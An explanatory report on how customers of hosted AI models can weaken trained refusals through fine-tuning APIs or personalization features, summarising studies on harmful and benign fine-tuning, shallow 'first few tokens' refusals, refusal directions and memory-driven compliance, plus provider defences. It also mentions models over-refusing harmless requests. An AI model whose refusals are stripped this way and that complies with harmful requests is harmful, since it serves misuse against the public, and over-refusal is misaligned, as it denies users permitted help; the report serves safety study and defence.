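# Personalization pipelines and fine-tuning APIs as routes to removing a model's safeguards

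## The two routes and what is being compared

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers. Customers use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests, and they never receive the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers train such models to decline requests they judge harmful, but customers can still influence a hosted model's behaviour in two ways. A fine-tuning API, a paid service, trains the model further on data the customer uploads. A personalization pipeline adapts the model's behaviour to one user based on that user's history, ratings or stated preferences. Both have ordinary uses, such as keeping a support bot to a company's style or helping an assistant remember a food allergy. Both can also make a model less likely to refuse requests, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the customer intends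 it.

On the fine-tuning route, a customer who wants a hosted model to stop declining her requests starts with a file of example conversations, each pairing a message with the answer the model should give. As Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, she uploads the file, the provider runs the training in its own private environment, and she receives a new endpoint, an address to which she can send requests. She cannot see the weights of either the original model or the changed one. She also controls little of the training. When Qi and colleagues ran jobs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could set only the number of passes over the data. The provider may also test the finished model before opening the endpoint. OpenAI, which is now winding down its fine-tuning service, tests each model in 13 categories of harm and blocks a model that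 fails too often in any of them.

On the personalization route, she talks to the model in the chat app, without uploading a training file or starting a job. She may also write standing instructions on how it should respond, or rate its answers if the app invites her to. The system then determines how to use this input. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to a given answer. When she next asks her question, the model has access to some of that material. Whether she has a "changed model" depends on the pipeline. It may be the same weights with a longer prompt, or it may include a small set of extra weights that the provider trained on her history.

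Researchers use the word "personalized" for both routes. In *Surgery*, a paper on defending fine-tuning services, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a model fine-tuned on an uploaded dataset a personalized model. In this report, that counts as fine-tuning, and "personalization" means only adapting to one user based on what that user does or states in ordinary use.

### Safeguards, and which of them a customer can reach

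*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to stop people eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. It sorts them by the attacker's position: system safeguards work against someone who already has access, access safeguards keep that person out, and maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time. Sorting by where a safeguard sits is more useful for comparing the two routes, because its location determines whether a customer's data can alter it. In this report, "safeguards" means the model's trained refusals, the filters around the model, and enforcement against accounts.

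A refusal is the trained behaviour of declining a request judged harmful, and it is encoded in the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, lists training on examples of refusals as one way to instil this behaviour, but treats the reliability of such training as an open question. It puts automated tools that monitor a model's inputs and outputs in a separate group. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how one developer combines the two. Claude, the company's model, learns during training to decline help with harmful illegal activities. Classifiers, which are other Claude models set up to detect particular violations, monitor conversations as they happen. The company also looks for patterns across an account, and it may warn the holder or close the account.

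Both routes change whether the model refuses. A separate classifier that monitors the traffic has its own weights, which neither an uploaded dataset nor a chat history changes, and an account ban takes effect however the model would have answered. So our customer could remove the refusals completely and still have a filter block the answer, or get a few answers and then lose the account. Developers therefore combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, an approach the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

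Safeguards outside the model are not fully independent of it. One of Anthropic's responses to a suspicious request is to add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before the user's message. A classifier outside the model triggers this step, but the instructions work only if the model follows them, and a model that has drifted from its original training may follow them less. The filters also protect only the models on which the provider runs them.

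### Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Suppose the dataset has $m$ examples, and example $i$ consists of a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them, Qi and colleagues write the goal as

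$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer. The negative logarithm of $p$ is large when $p$ is small and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches one. Training adjusts the weights slightly with each batch to lower the sum.

The formula has no term for the model's earlier behaviour or for requests outside the dataset, the two things that matter most for safeguards. The old refusals survive only if the new examples happen not to disturb them, and Qi and colleagues found that even small datasets can disturb them. A provider can add a term to limit how far the model changes, and much of the research on defences proposes such terms.

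Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, so that the model favours the preferred kind. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, offered it as a simpler substitute for a process with two stages. In the older process a developer first fits a reward model, which scores answers, to people's comparisons, and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. DPO goes straight from the comparisons to the language model, with this loss:

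$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$, both to the same prompt. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually a copy of $\pi_\theta$ from the start of this training. The gain $g(y)$ compares the probability of an answer to that prompt under $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The loss falls as $g(y_w)$ rises relative to $g(y_l)$. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most.

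The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. In the derivation, it sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the old behaviour, so a higher value means a smaller move. For example, for $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, $\beta$ times the difference between the two gains must be about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gains must differ by about 22. With $\beta$ at 2, a difference of 1.1 is enough, so training pushes less strongly after a much smaller change. According to OpenAI's guide, customers can choose a value between 0 and 2 or leave the choice to the platform, and high values are conservative. The guide also limits training data to single-turn exchanges and recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers first.

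Like SFT, DPO works the same way regardless of content. A developer can make the model refuse more by marking refusals as the preferred answers to harmful requests, but the same loss works equally well with the preference reversed. DPO's reference model provides some resistance to drift that plain SFT lacks, but on a service of this kind the customer can reduce it.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns where the change is stored. SFT or DPO can each run on top of it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave every original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the correction:

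$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ very small. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that Hu and colleagues used as their largest case, a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide holds about 151 million entries; with $r = 4$, the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with the model unchanged. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One copy of the original model and a hundred adaptations therefore fit in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. Files this small make it feasible for a provider to consider a separate adaptation for every user.

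### Three kinds of personalization

Memory, the simplest kind of personalization, consists of stored facts and preferences about a user that the system places in the model's prompt. The survey *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) writes the answer as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(x, U, M)$, where $x$ is the present question, $U$ a compact profile of the user and $M$ a record of past interactions. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a name or a favourite colour as things a user might explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember, while a liking for Thai food might carry over from an old chat into a question about lunch. Memory does not change the model's weights, so the trained refusals remain. But whether the model refuses depends on the whole prompt, which now includes memory.

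A personal reward model scores answers by how much a particular user is predicted to like them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) defines it as a function $r_u(x, y \mid \mathcal{C}_u)$, the score for answer $y$ to question $x$ given a set $\mathcal{C}_u$ of comparisons that user $u$ has made. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out that each person supplies only a few comparisons. A model trained on one user alone therefore overfits, so developers usually start from something learned across many users. The ranker in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a profile of the user's content and no preference labels, and on one family of tests it matched the best competing method that required such labels.

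The scores can steer a model without changing its weights. In that same work, the language model writes 64 candidate answers and the ranker picks one. *CARD* (2026) instead adjusts the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) by adding the personal reward to the model's estimate, but only for tokens the model already rates as likely. Both designs can therefore select only from what the model was already likely to write. If all 64 candidates are refusals, for example, the ranker can only choose the refusal this user would like best. A provider could remove this limit by using the scores to train the model, but that system would belong with the per-user adapters because it changes weights for one person.

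A per-user adapter is a small set of extra weights, often a LoRA, that a provider trains for one user and adds to a shared model. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, proposed one for each person, trained on that person's past behaviour and usually smaller than 1% of the base model. They wanted users to own their adapters and run them privately. In the hosted version this report covers, the provider keeps the adapter along with everything else. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives the training objective for this design, which is the same SFT loss with the user's history in place of the uploaded dataset. Training a per-user adapter is therefore very nearly a fine-tuning job, except that the customer never submits a file and the provider decides when to train,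 on which parts of the history and with what settings.

Adapters differ greatly in capacity. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, count 4.19 million trainable parameters per user in the version of Tan's method they tested. Their own design puts nearly all of the adaptation into components that users share and fits only eight parameters to each person, yet it did better on all six tasks. Those tasks, which included tagging films and predicting product ratings, do not measure refusals, so the results don't show whether eight parameters per user are enough to change them.

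The evidence on the three kinds also comes from different sources. Memory is a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI documents for its users, while the personal reward models and per-user adapters above come from research papers that test them on benchmarks.

All three differ from pooled training, which can look similar on the screen. When a user rates an answer, the developer may combine that rating with everybody else's and train one model for all. ChatGPT has a separate setting for this on personal accounts, "Improve the model for everyone", under which OpenAI may use chats and remembered information. The usual reward model for such training has a single scoring function for the whole population, so one person's odd tastes are mostly averaged out. Anyone who tried to weaken refusals this way would have to outweigh many other users, and would change the model for all of them. That is an attack on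 the developer's training data and falls outside this comparison. Some systems combine shared and personal training. *PLUME* (2026) describes how Tan's method first trains a common adapter on every user's data and then adds the personal one. In this report, a change made for one user counts as personalization only if it does not reach the others.

### The attacker, and the user who means no harm

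This report assumes that the attacker is a customer with ordinary access. She can open an account, pay for what is on sale, upload a dataset if the service accepts one, chat, rate answers and state preferences. She has no copy of the weights and no help from anyone inside the company, and the provider's own software does all the training. Qi and colleagues make much the same assumption for closed models, and so does *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), in which the attacker supplies a malicious dataset. The assumption excludes people who download an openly released model, since they can retrain it themselves and need neither route. It also excludes people who steal weights and outsiders who plant text in the memory a service keeps for another user.

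Qi and colleagues had in mind an attacker who wants to remove all of a model's safety rules, but someone with one harmful question needs only one answer. The usual measure of safeguard removal is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, which many papers call the attack success rate. A route that raises this rate only a little, or only on certain topics, could still be enough for someone with one question.

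Other customers lose safeguards unintentionally. Qi and colleagues imagine one who fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original training to hold, and ends up with a tutor that will produce harmful content. On the personalization side, *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no attack, in which a user's stored memories truthfully mention hiking. The model interprets a dangerous request as a question about campfires and answers it, although it refuses the same request when it has no memory.

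Wanting fewer refusals does not by itself indicate bad intent. Models over-refuse, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A pharmacist asking about lethal doses has good reason to want that fixed.

The two groups call for different treatment because a customer who damaged the refusals by accident will probably welcome a failed safety test and repair the dataset, whereas an attacker learns from the failure and tries again. Accidents are still useful evidence about attacks, since someone trying to remove the refusals should be able to do at least as much damage as someone who isn't. But a safeguard's survival in ordinary use is much weaker evidence that it would survive an attack.

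Five questions decide which route serves her better.

| Point of comparison | Question to ask of each route |
|---|---|
| Data | What must the customer supply, and how much of it, before refusals weaken? |
| Access | Who can use the route, and what must they show about who they are? |
| Cost | How much money, time and skill does an attempt take? |
| Moderation | Where does a check examine the data, the changed model or its answers? |
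| Observation | What can the developer see, and would it reveal what the customer is doing? |

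## What a fine-tuning job takes in, and how little data weakens refusals

A fine-tuning job starts with a text file. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI requires the JSONL format, in which each line holds one complete example conversation, with each message labeled to show who wrote it. The file needs at least ten lines. OpenAI reports seeing improvements with 50 to 100 examples and recommends starting with 50 carefully written ones. If those 50 make no difference, it advises the customer to rethink the task or prompt before writing more.

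The customer uploads the file through a web page or the API and receives an identifier for it, then creates a job by naming the starting model, the file and the training method, which is SFT by default. The starting model may be one that an earlier job produced. Training takes minutes or hours, depending on the size of the file. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a job on GPT-4.1 nano made ten passes over the data, trained on a total of 1,700 tokens and finished in about 15 minutes. The platform saves a copy of the model after each pass and keeps the last three. The customer can go back to one of these if the model improved early and then began to memorise the examples.

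A DPO job follows the same steps, but each line of the file OpenAI requires contains one prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred answer. The single-turn limit and the choice of $\beta$ described earlier also apply.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method that replaces the example answers with a grader, a program that gives each answer a numerical score. A grader may compare the answer with a reference text or have another model score it from zero to one. For each prompt, the platform samples several answers, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, caps the training file at 50,000, and offers the method only for o4-mini. If a model always fails at a task, no sampled answer scores above the others, so training has nothing to reinforce. A firm refusal would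 presumably be hard to weaken this way for the same reason, but the experiments below all use SFT or DPO and do not test this.

These figures are OpenAI's, and other providers may set different ones. The ten-line minimum is low, and researchers used the same amount of data in the best-known experiment on removing refusals.

### Ten harmful examples in 2023

In that experiment, Qi and colleagues trained two models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta that they trained themselves. They made five passes over 10, 50 or 100 examples.

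They then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. None of these instructions appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmful-compliance rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples, the rate was only three points higher. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took five updates to the weights, and to about 80% with 50 or 100. Developers had used thousands or millions of data points to train the models to refuse.

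Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, notes that the models also answered requests for things that were not in the fine-tuning data, such as malware. The researchers infer that fine-tuning added no new harmful skills, but removed what had kept the models from using abilities they already had from their original training.

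These results come from a 2023 model on a 2023 service. The researchers informed OpenAI before publishing, and the company now tests models after fine-tuning. The 88.8% is therefore poor evidence of what a customer who uploaded the same file would get today, though it is good evidence of how quickly fine-tuning can remove refusals when nothing stops the job.

### Ordinary datasets lower refusals too

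Qi and colleagues also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers that many researchers use to make models more useful. Each contains many thousands of examples. One pass over either was enough to raise harmful compliance in both models, which causes more trouble for defenders than the paper's first finding.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
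|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used each dataset's own system prompt. A collection of instructions about images had a similar effect on Llama, raising its rate from 0% to 18.8%. Refusals consistently weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. A single average can therefore hide the loss of most refusals in one area.

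Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something else, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one reduces the other.

Whatever the reason, the finding limits what a provider can achieve by searching uploaded files for harmful content. A perfect detector of harmful text would stop the file of ten harmful examples. It would correctly let Alpaca through, since Alpaca is ordinary material, but GPT-3.5 Turbo would still answer almost a third of the harmful test requests after training on it. The harm comes from what training does to the model, not from harmful text in the file. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) likewise describes harmless samples as usually harder to guard against than harmful ones, which a toxicity detector can filter out. A content check also reveals nothing about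 intent here, since a tutoring company and an attacker could upload the same file. Only a check on the finished model's behaviour could catch this weakening of refusals.

The problem has persisted since GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmless preference pairs led four OpenAI models to comply with about 55 to 82% of harmful requests.

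### How reliably ordinary training does damage

Later studies disagree about how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals when the customer has no bad intent. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, and its harmful-compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same training raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 7.3% to 63.6%. But when they trained a LoRA on the same amount of data, Llama ended at 2.4%, slightly safer than it began. It took 5,000 examples for the LoRA version to reach 44.8%.

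The full retraining also damaged the model's general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, while the LoRA version trained on 100 examples stayed at 68.2. A business would probably notice such a large drop and discard the model. The 75.4% therefore comes partly from training that damaged the model overall, and a customer who tunes carefully may lose much less.

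In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers across the field often pick training settings arbitrarily, while practitioners pick the ones that work best for their task. They trained four open models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, and put 1,840 harmful questions to the models after each pass through the training data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. By the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as when they started. A 4-billion-weight model had become safer, and only the smallest, with one billion weights, had become less safe on average.

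They also found a flaw in how safety was measured. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful questions the same way, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some published losses of safety may therefore be measurement errors. The Alpaca results are less likely to be affected because models trained on Alpaca answer in normal prose.

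Results for specialised models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models less safe but made UltraMedical safer. The UltraMedical result suggests that specialisation need not weaken refusals, at least when developers plan to preserve them.

Small losses can also add up over several jobs when a service accepts a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, then legal, then programming data, with 5,000 examples of each. A combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. A provider that compared each new version only with the previous one could miss much of a decline like this, so it is better to compare each version with the original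 model.

### Refusal sits in the first few tokens

One explanation for how quickly a model loses its refusals is that a refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of the response. A model that begins with "I cannot" will almost always go on to refuse, but with a different opening it may well answer the harmful request. Fine-tuning may therefore need to change only those first few tokens to change how the model responds.

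The SFT loss puts most of its pressure in exactly that place. The loss for one example is a sum over the tokens of the target answer:

$$-\log p(a \mid s,u) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} -\log p(a_t \mid s,u,a_{<t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $a_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the training file contains an answer to a request that the model firmly refuses, the model might give the first token of that answer a probability of 0.001, which adds about 6.9 to the loss. Later tokens are easier to predict once the answer has begun, so the model might give each one a probability of 0.5, which adds about 0.7. Both probabilities are illustrative. The first token therefore changes the weights much more than any later one.

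*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which shares its lead author with the 2023 experiment, gives several kinds of evidence that real models behave like this. On the same 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but that rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The opening alone made this model look nearly as safe as the safety-trained one, so safety training could get most of its apparent success by teaching openings. In a token-by-token comparison on harmful answers, the two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

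They next fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked its refusals during training. The model complied with 1.5% of harmful requests at the start, 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most for the first tokens of its answers.

All of this shows that the early tokens and the refusals change together. To test whether the first causes the second, the researchers changed the training method so that it protected the early tokens. Their method multiplies the push from each token by a weight:

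$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(a_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t)]\big)$$

The symbols mean the same as in DPO, with the original model, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$, as the fixed reference. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as a token's probability rises above its value under the original model. When a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t$ at 2, and about 0.89 with $\beta_t$ at 0.1. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Training could therefore change most of the answer freely but had little effect on the first five tokens.

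After ordinary training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful-compliance rate of 88.9%, compared with 4.6% when the first five tokens were protected. Training on a harmless dataset of chat summaries raised the rate to 23.4% without protection and 3.2% with it, and the model learned to summarise almost equally well. This is the most persuasive evidence for the few-tokens account, because protecting only those tokens prevented most of the damage. A hosted provider could also adopt this defence, since it runs the training.

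In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model and identified the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on harmful questions. "I", "cannot" and "but" were near the top. Making these tokens more likely throughout an answer cut harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples, the probability it gave the 50 tokens fell along with its safety. But banning the tokens raised harmful compliance only to 41.5%, so the model could evidently refuse in some ways without them.

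Training can make refusals less shallow than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that made unsafe text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its effect was 2.7 times as strong as that of standard DPO. Deeper refusals may still not be enough to withstand harmful fine-tuning, though. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues also trained a model to go back to refusing partway through a harmful answer. It kept its refusals better than the original model when they fine-tuned it on ordinary data, but it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

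Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than ten billion weights, because the tests require access to a model's internal workings. The developers of the largest hosted models are best placed to check whether refusal behavior is located in the same place in those models.

### Many topics share one mechanism

The few-tokens account explains why refusals change quickly, but it does not fully explain why examples on a few topics affect so many others. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the model's internal state before it writes anything. This state is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each that controlled refusal.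 The models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions of many kinds when this direction was suppressed, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for a list of yoga's health benefits, which a model declined because it said yoga could be dangerous.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crimes and of questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. The researchers explain this by saying that all kinds of refusal share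 a core of internal features, with further features for particular topics and styles. But when they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, while the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

If refusing to help with fraud and refusing to write malware depend on the same core, training that weakens this core through one topic will weaken both refusals. That fits the broad losses that Qi and colleagues found in 2023. The explanation is still an inference, because the studies of directions in models' internal states changed those states directly rather than fine-tuning the models.

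*RefusalGuard* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by tracking the refusal-related structure inside Llama-3.1-8B during training on ten harmful examples. As harmful compliance rose, harmful requests activated the structure progressively less, and the structure drifted from its original position. The same happened with LoRA, so the protection LoRA gave against 100 ordinary examples evidently does not extend to harmful ones.

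Ordinary data seems to work differently. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues examined successive layers of a Llama model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. The signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. They conclude that the model still recognises a harmful request and has lost only the last step, from recognising to refusing. As further support, they copied the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original's lean towards refusal. This is weak evidence, because a model chooses its next token directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state nearly guarantees the result.

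Some researchers instead blame conflict between the new examples and the old safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least by one measure. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random 100, so conflict worsens the loss but isn't necessary for it. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) traces the loss to parts of the model that handle both refusal and hallucination, the invention of false facts. Training for accuracy makes those parts less active, which also weakens refusal. *RefusalGuard* argues that general forgetting, the simplest explanation, is insufficient on its own. These explanations are compatible, and no experiment cited here compares all of them on the same model.

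Refusals are also easy to restore, which suggests that ordinary training leaves much of what they depend on in place. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance down to 0% with ten safety examples after the 100-example run, and with 50 after a 5,000-example run. A provider could therefore add safety examples to a customer's job with little extra training, but they work less well alongside harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 23.0% of the harmful test requests, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% before fine-tuning.

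## What a personalization pipeline takes in, and how far it can move refusals

Personalization can begin with a single sentence, whereas a fine-tuning job needs a file of at least ten examples. A signed-in user of Google's Gemini app can tell the assistant what to remember, either in the settings or during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as not owning a car, being an English teacher or always wanting vegetarian recipes. The recipe entry is a standing instruction rather than a fact, and it can affect any later chat.

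Users also supply material unintentionally. Google says that for each prompt, Gemini checks the user's instructions, past chats and connected Google apps for anything helpful, and uses what it finds as additional context. The feature is optional, and users can also turn it off for a single chat.

ChatGPT works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists a memory summary in addition to the sources described earlier. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that picks out useful information from a user's chat history. By OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Personal context therefore influences answers more than it did a year ago, but this measure doesn't show whether refusals also changed.

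All of this is memory. Neither OpenAI nor Google documents a personal reward model or separately trained weights for each user of its assistant. OpenAI may train on memories, but its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes this as improving its models "for everyone", which is pooled training. Either company could be running something it has not documented, but as far as is publicly known, a customer who wants fewer refusals from these two assistants in late 2026 can influence them only through text in the prompt. The research on reward models and adapters is mostly relevant to what providers might build next.

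### Memory and the hiking problem

Memory leaves the weights unchanged, so the original refusals return if the user deletes the stored text. In principle, the user could get the same effect on an answer by typing the stored sentence next to the question. Memory adds persistence and perhaps some authority, since a provider's software may place stored text among instructions to which the model gives more weight than an ordinary message.

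PS-Bench is the most direct test of how ordinary memories affect refusals. Guo and colleagues built this benchmark for *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, the study with the hiking example. They used ten fictional users with long, harmless chat histories about work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored these histories and retrieved three memories for each new question. The researchers asked harmful questions from five existing test sets, covering eight categories that included hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. For comparison, they asked the same models the same questions with the same "personal assistant" prompt but no information about the user. An automated judge counted an answer as harmful if it complied with the request and gave usable detail.

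| Model | Harmful compliance without memory | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

Average harmful compliance rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Guo and colleagues report relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. In absolute terms, the smallest is a rise of less than four percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest is a rise of about 22 points for DeepSeek. Compliance fell in some categories. For instance, GPT-4o-mini gave slightly fewer harmful answers about abuse with four of the five memory systems than with none.

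The paper's opening example shows a smaller effect. Adding memories of one fictional user, Audrey, through the A-Mem system raised harmful compliance from 1.4% to 5.8% on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful instructions. By comparison, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples in 2023 raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models, questions and judges differ, but measurement differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

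Guo and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how each system stores memories. Mem0 keeps more abstract notes and did the least damage on four of the five models, while systems that keep detailed episodes generally did more. Their results support this explanation only partly, because A-Mem keeps detailed episodes and had the highest rate of the five systems on two models but the lowest on GPT-4o. A memory system that looks safe with one model may not be safe with another, so a provider would have to test its own combination.

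The content of the memories also affected harmful compliance. The researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, illness or loneliness, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o, harmful compliance rose mainly in the category that matched the theme and stayed level or fell in the others. On a harder set of questions written for each user, Qwen3-235B's rate with one memory system ranged from 15.9% for Evan, whose chats concern daily routine, to 40.8% for Deborah, who has lost close family members and relies on the assistant for emotional support. An average over users would not show this range, and the users with the highest rates may be those whom a harmful answer would hurt most.

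Guo and colleagues call the problem "intent legitimation", in which the model treats the memories as an innocent reason for the request. They looked for signs of this inside Qwen3-8B. Without memory, the model's internal state for harmful questions resembled its state for known harmful instructions. Adding memories moved it towards the state for harmless instructions. The fine-tuned Llama model in the previous section seemed to behave differently, since it still recognised harmful requests but no longer refused them. Each finding comes from a single small model, but if both hold for other models, memory changes how a model interprets a request, while ordinary fine-tuning changes how it responds to requests it still interprets correctly.

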